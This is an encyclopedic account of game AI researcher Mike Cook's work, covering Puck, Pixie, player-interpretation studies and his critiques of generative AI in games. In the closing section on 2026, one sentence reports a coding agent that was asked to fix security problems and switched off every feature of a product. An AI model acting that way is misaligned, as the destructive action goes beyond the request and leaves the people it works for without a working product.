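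The order of the colours affects the two players differently, though the rules look the same for both. If player 2 has three orange pieces in a row with an empty square at the end, player 1 can't block the line with a green piece, because player 2 would flip it to orange and win. Player 1 has to flip one of the three orange pieces to pink instead. If player 1 has three green pieces in a row, player 2 can temporarily block the line with an orange piece, because an orange piece takes two flips to turn green. Pink pieces also hinder player 2, who has to turn them green, giving them to player 1, before turning them orange. Cook thinks player 1 has a slight advantage, and he hadn't expected Puck's first version to find a game like this.

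Cook writes that a line of four pieces wins the game, but the description Puck generated requires five or more. Puck can vary the length of a winning line, so each number could be right for some version of the game. Cook does not mention the mismatch, though he discusses another fault in the description, which makes it sound as if a single tap both flips a piece and places one.

### What people made of Puck

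Cook also presents Antitrust, a two-player game on a 5 by 5 board, which Science News Explores' *AI, make me a video game* likens to a reverse Connect Four. Players take turns to place pieces, and any line of four or more in one colour is removed. When the board is full, the player with the most pieces wins. If nobody made a line, the first player would win with 13 of the 25 squares, but players can force each other to make lines, so the leader is always at risk. Cook calls Antitrust a cherry-picked example. Puck gave two other games higher scores at the time, but Cook thought both were worse. He has since added more metrics.

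Mads Johansen of the IT University of Copenhagen connected Puck to Squeezer, his tool for generating animations and sounds that respond to a player's actions. In *Challenges in Generating Juice Effects for Automatically Designed Games*, Johansen and Cook (2021) asked more than 100 people to rate the look of Antitrust and an established puzzle called SameGame. Each person compared a plain version, one with effects by a human expert and one with generated effects. The generated effects could improve people's opinion of a game, but people did not rate them above the expert's. The players judged presentation, so the results provide little evidence of how well Puck designs rules.

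Cook had only informal evidence about Puck itself. It ran for three days without problems at the WASD games expo in London in April 2022, where it designed hundreds of games and visitors marked several as favourites. The early testers were volunteers who followed game AI researchers on social media. One found "the beginnings of a good game" after a couple of hours, but users found the generated descriptions confusing. People had downloaded Puck 260 times when Cook wrote the paper, but he had not yet run a user study and the program doesn't track its users, so nobody knew how many downloads led to anyone playing a game.

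### The case against "Infinite Rembrandt" machines

Cook thinks people outside his field tend to present creative AI as an "Infinite Rembrandt" machine that would produce endless masterpieces on demand, usually instantly and for free. His example is the publicity for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 program that makes pictures from written descriptions. His main argument for Puck is that it offers creative software a different goal. He gave Puck three principles.

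Cook wanted Puck to work at a human pace, taking days, weeks or even months over a full game. He also wanted it to be open, so it stores its games as text files that users can read and edit, even if their edits break the program. Finally, he wanted each copy to be individual. Puck keeps a record of every game and test, and each copy was meant to form its own consistent opinions from this history, including bad ones. In the released version, the copies have made different games but all evaluate them by the same metrics. Cook had experimented with having Puck work out guidelines from its own results, such as which modules need each other, but the guidelines weren't yet good enough to use.

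Cook wants Puck to take part in a community of people who make games, not just to supply games. Its slowness is no merit to someone who only wants a game, but it gives the community the time it needs to try a design, comment on it and look forward to the next. Puck's name reflects this role. Rock Paper Shotgun's *This AI will design new video games for you to play* quotes Puck's FAQ, which compares the program to a mischievous household spirit and includes a request to treat it "not as a servant or a tool, but as a friend".

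His answer is persuasive about supply. By his figures, the website where he released Puck already hosted 357,000 free games in 2021, so there was no shortage of games for a faster program to fix. His answer is a weaker argument for slow computing, because a fast program could share its work slowly. Cook partly accepts this, saying that if Puck became much faster he would fill the time with other activities, such as playing games and giving feedback. He had not yet done the user study that could show whether people want a program in their community at all.

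### Whom game AI serves

Cook's politics also shaped Puck. Cook (2021) argues in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* that researchers in his field have duties to game developers, hobbyists, the public and one another, and have largely failed to meet them.

On labour, he asks who AI will make game development easier for. Tools that generate textures and trees are common in the industry, yet he sees little sign that overwork has declined, and games have become bigger and more expensive. He thinks companies buy these tools to get more work out of the same hours. He does not compare working hours before and after the tools were adopted, so his argument mainly shows that researchers who promise relief from overwork have not proved it. He wants authors to include a statement on how their work might affect jobs. Years later he told Repa, in *Entrevista com Mike Cook por Marcus Repa*, that companies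 were already hiring fewer juniors because they believed AI could do simple tasks.

He also objects to what he calls the tyranny of scale. By OpenAI's estimate, the computing power behind major AI results grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, which left universities competing on money instead of ideas. Cook argues that the richest companies would stay ahead even as the technology got cheaper, because the computing power behind leading results had been doubling every 3.4 months, while the cost of training a network for one standard image task was halving only every 16 months. He asked conferences to make authors disclose their computing costs and to create a track for work on very simple machines. Puck is in keeping with these proposals, since it runs on a home computer.

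His most confrontational demand was that conferences reject papers from military organisations and papers with military aims. He counted 28 papers with military funding or authors at two conferences over five years, 15 of them from the latest year. He acknowledged that some colleagues depended on such grants for their jobs and visas, and proposed helping them move away from military funding over time. In 2022 he disclosed that his own funder, the Royal Academy of Engineering, had arms manufacturers among its partners, though they had no connection with his fellowship.

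### Ruins for players to interpret

Alongside Puck, Cook studied how players interpret software-generated worlds. In 2018 he made *Nothing Beside Remains* for PROCJAM, the jam he had founded. The player explores a ruined desert village and tries to work out what happened to it. *Generative Forensics* (Cook, 2020) explains that the program first simulates the village's life in turns. Temperature and the number of dangerous animals vary at random. Heat damages the ecosystem and affects the crops, the animals kill villagers, and surplus food lets the population grow. The village falls when the ecosystem, the population or the food reaches zero. Cook ran the simulation 500 times and adjusted it until these three causes of collapse were about equally common.

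The program then builds the ruins from the final state of the simulation. For example, a healthy ecosystem leaves large lakes, and many predators leave many skeletons. Only an engraving in the place of worship states the cause for certain, and players don't know that. Other details, such as the number of farms, have no cause in the simulation, but players interpret those too. Every village has a sacred number, which sets how many legs its chairs have. One player found seven-legged chairs and correctly guessed that the number was sacred, while another found three-legged chairs and thought each had lost a leg.

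In January 2023, soon after Cook left for King's, he and Florence Smith Nicholls, a researcher at Queen Mary, studied this with a larger group. In *That Darned Sandstorm*, Smith Nicholls and Cook (2023) analysed responses from 187 players. Some versions of the village contained a pocket watch, out of place among the ancient remains. When asked to pick one object and explain it, 18 of the 51 players who had examined the watch chose it (35%), compared with 19% for a statue and 8% for a trident. Several decided that an earlier explorer had dropped it. The difference was statistically significant, but the information sheet had mentioned an out-of-place object, which may have prompted players to look for one.

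Cook also worked with Sara Cardinale and Younès Rabii in these years, and thanks them, along with Johansen and Smith Nicholls, for contributing to Puck. According to Issue Journal, Rabii was a game designer studying for a PhD at Queen Mary on the relationship between a game's rules and its story. Rabii and Cook analysed records of chess games using a method that learns how words are related from the words that appear near them. *Hunt Takes Hare* (2024), which builds on this work, reports that the method captured real relationships between events in chess, though the results depended on how the researchers wrote down the moves and whether the players were experts.

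Players in the village study also found meaning in a bug in Cook's code. The game froze when they walked off the northern or southern edge of the map, but the sand kept moving and the sound of wind continued. Some concluded that they were lost in a sandstorm, and that the same storm had destroyed the village. One supposed that a person had placed "that darned sandstorm" by hand.

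## King's College London: tools for game developers and public writing on generative AI (2022–2026)

Cook joined the Department of Informatics at King's College London as a Senior Lecturer in September 2022, a few months after he released Puck. He told King's College London that he moved for the chance to lead a new area of AI research focused on games. He still holds the post, and he also leads a research hub and is deputy head of a research group.

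Cook said in King's College London's *AI researcher and game designer, Dr Michael Cook, joins the Department* (2022) that headlines about big, expensive systems made AI seem scary and confusing. He wanted to build simpler systems that explain themselves and leave people in control. The headlines were increasingly about generative AI, machine-learning models trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images, sound or code on request. His research at King's has mostly focused on other approaches, but his writing for the public has dealt with generative AI directly.

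### Pixie: new mechanics for other people's games

Mechanic Miner, the part of ANGELINA4 that invented mechanics, worked only in a game Cook had written for it. Cook (2025), in *Pixie*, presents an add-on for Unity that can work on games it has never encountered, and that writes short pieces of code instead of just changing the value of a variable. A developer first has to prepare the game:

1. Label the parts of the code that Pixie may use, such as the player's speed. Pixie ignores everything else, which prevents accidents and lets the developer narrow the search.
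2. Add "hooks" at the points where new code should run, for example whenever a ball hits a brick.
3. Set up a test scene that plays itself, using either a simple automatic player or a script that presses certain buttons at certain times.
4. Write a formula that scores each test. It might reward points, survival time or closeness to an exit.

Pixie then runs an evolutionary search with a single population. Each candidate has two to six lines of code for each hook. A line can create a variable, set a value or run one of the available functions. If the line needs a number, Pixie might take one from the game, reuse a variable from an earlier line, or pick from a fixed list that includes 0.5, 1.1 and 10. Pixie compiles the code while the game is running, plays the test scene and records the score.

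To build the next generation, Pixie keeps the best candidate and adds two mutated copies of it and two new random candidates. It does the same for the second-best candidate, and so on down the ranking, until the population is full. To mutate a candidate, it picks a line from one hook and rewrites that line and everything after it. If it picks the third line of five, the first two stay the same, so the new lines can still use any variables those two create.

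Cook used populations of about 15 to 20 for 8 to 10 generations. With 20 candidates, the four best would supply the whole next generation, and eight of its members would be new random code. A run would test at most 200 candidates, so this is a broad search for ideas with little refinement. That suits Cook's purpose, because he describes the code as usually very poor and expects developers to program the idea properly themselves.

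Cook tried Pixie on five of other people's open-source games. In a version of *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, he asked for code that raised the score. Pixie often just awarded extra points, so he removed the labels from the scoring code. One of its suggestions made the ball grow each time it hit a brick, until each hit set off another and the ball cleared the board. Another reversed the ball's vertical direction a second time after each hit, so that it carried on through the bricks, like a power-up already in most versions of *Breakout*.

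In a dodgeball game, Cook rewarded Pixie for narrowing the gap in survival time between an automatic player with quick reactions and one with slow reactions. Pixie either flooded the room with balls, which overwhelmed both players, or moved balls outside the room, which made the game easy for both. Cook got a better result by rewarding Pixie when the player visited more of the room. Pixie made footballs that released very slow tennis balls whenever they hit a wall. The slow balls were easy to dodge but gradually filled the screen, so the player had to keep moving to find a safe path. Cook thought this was innovative and unlike anything in the original game.

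For a golf game, Cook scripted a series of button presses that failed to finish a level, instead of using an automatic player. He then used Pixie to generate a second button that would get the ball closer to the hole. In one solution, the button briefly inflated the ball, which pressed against the edge of the level and rolled towards the hole.

The way a developer writes a game also affects what Pixie finds. *Arkanoid* plays much like *Breakout*, but in the version Cook used, a ball large enough to touch several bricks at once could stop registering hits. Pixie therefore made the ball grow only when it hit a wall, which happened less often. In a much larger program, a clone of the action game *Vampire Survivors*, Pixie created a gun that does little damage but knocks enemies far back. It struggled to make weapons that killed enemies, partly because weapon damage was hard to reach in the code.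 Pixie can't write loops or "if" statements, which limits the behaviour it can create.

Cook then showed clips of eight mechanics to 17 game developers, who rated them from 1 to 5. For Pixie's designs only, he also asked whether the mechanic was usable in its current form.

| Mechanic | Designer | Surprising | Successful | Clear | Usable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*: ball passes through bricks | Human | 1.71 | 4.76 | 4.82 | – |
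| *Breakout*: bullets | Human | 2.65 | 4.71 | 4.76 | – |
| *Breakout*: growing ball | Pixie | 3.94 | 4.29 | 4.71 | 2.12 |
| *Breakout*: double reflection | Pixie | 3.88 | 4.18 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Dodgeball: large tracking ball | Human | 3.24 | 4.18 | 4.35 | – |
| Dodgeball: wall trackers | Human | 3.06 | 2.65 | 4.65 | – |
| Dodgeball: growing ball | Pixie | 2.82 | 4.65 | 4.76 | 3.82 |
| Dodgeball: ball that releases others | Pixie | 2.35 | 4.71 | 4.12 | 3.41 |

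Pixie's *Breakout* mechanics surprised the developers more than the human-designed ones but seemed less ready to use. Its dodgeball mechanics were less surprising and more usable. Pixie's double reflection does nearly the same thing as the human-designed pass-through, yet its surprise score was more than twice as high, and the developers found it much less clear. They knew which mechanics came from Pixie, so the label may explain part of the difference in surprise, as it may have for ANGELINA at Ludum Dare. Cook picked the examples himself and the developers couldn't play them, and he draws no strong conclusions from the ratings.

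Cook was still planning a study of how easily developers could use Pixie themselves. That is the more important test, because Pixie leaves them some of the hardest work. He admits that even experienced AI researchers find scoring formulas difficult to write, and that building an automatic player is still a research problem for many games. But developers who manage it can change the system's criteria for a good game, an ability Mark Nelson said in 2012 that they would need.

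Cook chose not to use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write Pixie's code. Pixie runs on a laptop, needs no training data and doesn't depend on an outside company. A 2024 study of ChatGPT as a design partner also led him to suspect that language models would suggest tamer ideas. ChatGPT couldn't see the game's code in that study, however, and Cook didn't compare Pixie with a language model. *Mortar* (2026), which describes another system that evolves game mechanics, cites Pixie.

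### Game design as generative design

In November 2025, Cook presented a second paper at the same conference, *Game Design Is Generative Design*. Generative design is the use of randomness, simulation or complex algorithms in a creative work. Cook (2025) observes that this skill remains uncommon in the games industry because it is intimidating to learn. He argues that designing a game is already generative design, and that teaching the two as one activity would help newcomers. The comparison makes sense, since a designer writes rules without knowing everything players will do with them, much as a programmer writes a level generator without seeing every level. The paper reports surveys of 261 players and 126 designers, and introduces the term "procedural gameplay system" for a subset of the generative systems in games.

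That July, Cook, M Charity of the University of Richmond and the designer Nicolaas Vas had organised a week-long seminar for researchers and designers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In *New Frontiers in AI for Game Design*, they explain how they handled disagreement over generative AI. At Florence Smith Nicholls's suggestion, each working group gave its project a colour. Green meant that generative AI was central to the project, red meant that the group would avoid it entirely, and yellow meant that people could use it but it wasn't the focus. Participants could then choose a group whose project they didn't object to, and many chose yellow.

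The participants made almost a dozen playable games. Dagstuhl's *New Frontiers in AI for Game Design* lists one of them, *Game Generator Generator Game*, which Cook made with Younès Rabii and others. He also worked on a visual version of a language for describing videogames. Another group's discussions led Cook, Charity and three others to write a paper on what AI researchers could learn from speedrunning, the practice of finishing a game as fast as possible.

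King's College London also lists his systems Bluecap, another game-designing AI, and Magpie, a visual tool for livecoding, in which people write and change code as a live performance. Cook and Gillian Smith ran a livecoding workshop at Dagstuhl. During the November conference, Cook (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he had begun to think he should apply his work to fields such as medicine, but that the week had made the idea seem "so laughable".

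### Products, discoveries and untested systems

When Cook was a student, few people believed that AI could be creative. By the time he reached King's, he thought people had become "almost too willing" to believe it. In *Reimagining AI Futures* (2023), Cook argued that companies encourage this belief by presenting new AI systems as scientific discoveries when they are products. This makes AI seem to have only one possible future, even though people can refuse a product or demand a different one.

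He also objected that OpenAI, DeepMind and a handful of other companies had used their spending power to control the message about AI, and had gained disproportionate influence over governments, including at that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. He wanted regulation, more openness and a wider range of people taking part in decisions. He wrote that people don't need to know how to build a nuclear power station to have an opinion about one.

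Cook also worried that health and legal systems were coming to rely on AI without knowing whether it was safe. He argued that people would ask about the long-term effects of a new drug before taking it, but weren't asking the same about AI. His comparison supports a demand for testing but doesn't show which uses are dangerous, because he named no particular system and examined no test results.

In a February 2024 feature from the magazine *Edge*, carried by Readly (2024), Cook complained that many recent proposals for AI in games would replace "things people already do just fine", such as writing and art. He contrasted them with the *Creatures* games of the 1990s, which used AI for characters that learned from experience.

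A year later Microsoft introduced Muse, a model that generates video of the fighting game *Bleeding Edge* in response to a player's controls. When Phil Spencer, who ran Microsoft's games business, suggested that such technology could preserve old games, Cook was among the critics quoted in Push Square's *Phil Spencer Posits Generative AI Tech Preserving Old Games* (2025). He also told Science News Explores that Oasis, a model that imitates *Minecraft*, was like a dream or memory of it and "isn't an actual game".

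Julian Togelius of New York University was more impressed. In NYU Tandon's *Microsoft's Muse AI edits video games on the fly*, he praised Muse's consistent video and could see developers using it. Katja Hofmann, who led the work at Microsoft, told Science News Explores that a designer could sketch a level and see how it might play before a team built it. An approximate copy may be good enough for that, even if it would be a poor way to preserve a game.

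Cook objected more fundamentally to large companies' control over generative AI. He compared the technology to the huge robot suits in Japanese cartoons, which only one person gets to drive, because only large companies can afford to build the models and decide how they work. He said Puck was more like a Pokémon because it was small and friendly, and its owner could change it.

### "Electric Nightmares"

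Cook set out his position most fully in 2024, in a four-part series for the games website Rock Paper Shotgun. In the first part, *To understand the future of generative AI, we need better language*, he cites an industry survey in which 31% of developers used generative AI at work and 49% of studios used it. He notes that these figures could cover anything from making all of a game's art to writing emails with ChatGPT, so he proposes three pairs of terms to distinguish AI systems. An online system generates material while someone plays, and an offline one does so during development. Players directly notice the output of a visible system, such as pictures, but not that of an invisible one, such as networking code. A heavy system is trained on billions of items scraped from the internet, and a light one on a smaller collection gathered and processed by hand.

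Cook predicted that the useful tools would be offline, invisible and light, unlike the most heavily promoted ones. His precedent was SpeedTree, a specialised tree-making program that environment artists had used for over twenty years while more ambitious plans for procedural generation came and went.

The second article, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Protecting art from generative AI is vital, now and for the future*, is about training data. It gives the example of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images gathered automatically with little filtering. Cook leaves the legality of such copying to the courts. He argues that creative work is important to society, and that the models exist only because people spent decades, even centuries, making the work they learn from. If AI makes creative jobs less secure, the harm might take years to notice and decades to reverse.

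In Rock Paper Shotgun's *For a best-case scenario future*, Cook describes uses of AI he would welcome. He likes *iNNk*, in which one player draws a word for a friend to guess before an AI does, because it creates a new kind of play. He also likes an experiment based on the difficult platform game *Celeste*, where the player controls only the jump button and an AI controls the rest. He objects that nobody's taste guides most generative AI. *Spelunky*'s level generator reflects Derek Yu's ideas about levels, but a model trained on millions of strangers' work doesn't reflect any one person's ideas in this way. Cook proposes letting creative people edit and reshape the models, using data whose owners have consented.

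The series ends with a test for new technology, which Cook takes from two science policy researchers of the late 1990s. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Solving the problems of generative AI is everyone's responsibility*, he explains that an invention needs both credibility and comfort. People must want it and think it is good, and it must fit easily into their lives. Virtual reality has impressive games but lacks comfort because it is tiring and expensive. NFTs, a form of digital ownership certificate, became easy to use, but few players wanted them. Cook thought generative AI had not yet shown that it had either quality. Its results were unreliable, and developers had no guarantee that a service they rented would stay affordable or even exist in a year.

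His main example is *AI Dungeon*, a 2019 text adventure that OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote as people played. Commentators praised it as the future of games. Its creator, Nick Walton, estimated that at its peak the company paid OpenAI $200,000 a month to run the model. The company also had to restrict what players could do after some used the game to generate violent abuse fantasies. The model often produced sexual content about minors, apparently without prompting. By 2024 players were complaining about poor writing, expensive subscriptions and restrictive filters. The case shows that a popular demonstration can have high costs and other problems that aren't obvious at first, but it is only one early game, and later models may differ in cost and writing quality. Cook wrote that these problems didn't make generative AI "useless or doomed", or mean that nobody could use it ethically.

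### Game workers

Cook also looked for solutions outside AI laboratories, including in union negotiations. While at Falmouth, he had already written for *Notes from Below*, a publication about work and workers' organising. After moving to King's, he discussed going on strike in *Mike Cook on Being on Strike*, a One Cool Thing podcast episode. King's also lists him in connection with a workshop on making games for worker organising, which aimed to bring together researchers, game workers and union organisers.

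In November 2025 Cook shared a message of support for 31 developers whom Rockstar Games had fired while they were working on *Grand Theft Auto VI*. The message said they "deserve a union". Rockstar accused the developers of gross misconduct, while they called the dismissals union busting.

### Generative AI in games by 2026

The technology has advanced quickly since Cook wrote his series. In October 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) described an "inflection point" for making games with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs from plain-language requests. He also described a case where a team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix security problems and it switched off every feature of their product. Coding agents fit two parts of Cook's forecast, since developers use them offline and players rarely see their work directly. But the leading agents are heavy, so Cook was wrong to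 expect light systems to prevail, at least in programming.

His complaint about replacing people has held up better. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of reviews on the online games shop Steam, concludes that developers mainly use generative AI to replace human labour in art, voice acting and translation. Some players reject this even when the results are acceptable, because of what it suggests about a developer's attitude to the craft. Players were more accepting of AI that writes dialogue or changes the story in response to their actions, which the paper links to Cook's idea of procedural gameplay systems. Reviews only reflect uses that players know about, so they provide little evidence about AI-generated code.

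Many developers remain reluctant too. Wood (2026) gathered the views of more than 30 in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, but a journalist chose them, so their answers can't show how common any opinion is. In *I look at AI almost like a toddler*, an artist from the early *Halo* games told Gerblick (2026) that AI won't help people who don't know what they're doing. By contrast, a former head of the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto IV* expects players to embrace generative AI and is most interested in how it could change gameplay. Collins (2026), in *My firm is more interested in what AI can do*, wasn't fully convinced, and thought that AI in games hadn't yet had its *Toy Story* moment. Cook had also hoped for new kinds of play, so he and the former studio head disagree more about how likely they are than about whether they would be worthwhile.

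Philip and Andrew Oliver, the twins who created the *Dizzy* games in the 1980s, are a harder case for Cook's argument. They told Szczepaniak (2026), in *If I Didn't Have These Powerful Tools, I Wouldn't Do It*, that this is "an incredible time to be alive for a creator". If they wouldn't make a game without generative AI, using it takes no job from an artist or programmer on that game. McFerran (2026) reports in *One Person Even Shouted That We Were Nazis* that Philip Oliver has stood by his view despite abuse. Generative AI also helped John Hester, a retired software developer, with a smaller project in 2025. He told Science News Explores that he had made a playable version of *Pac-Man* in about two hours by describing what he wanted to the chatbot Grok, without writing any code.

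Cook had already accepted part of this argument in his Rock Paper Shotgun series. He thought AI translation could open up hundreds of thousands of hobbyist and abandoned games that nobody would ever pay to translate. But he pointed out that unpaid fans gain experience and form communities by translating such games, and that AI could take some of those opportunities away.
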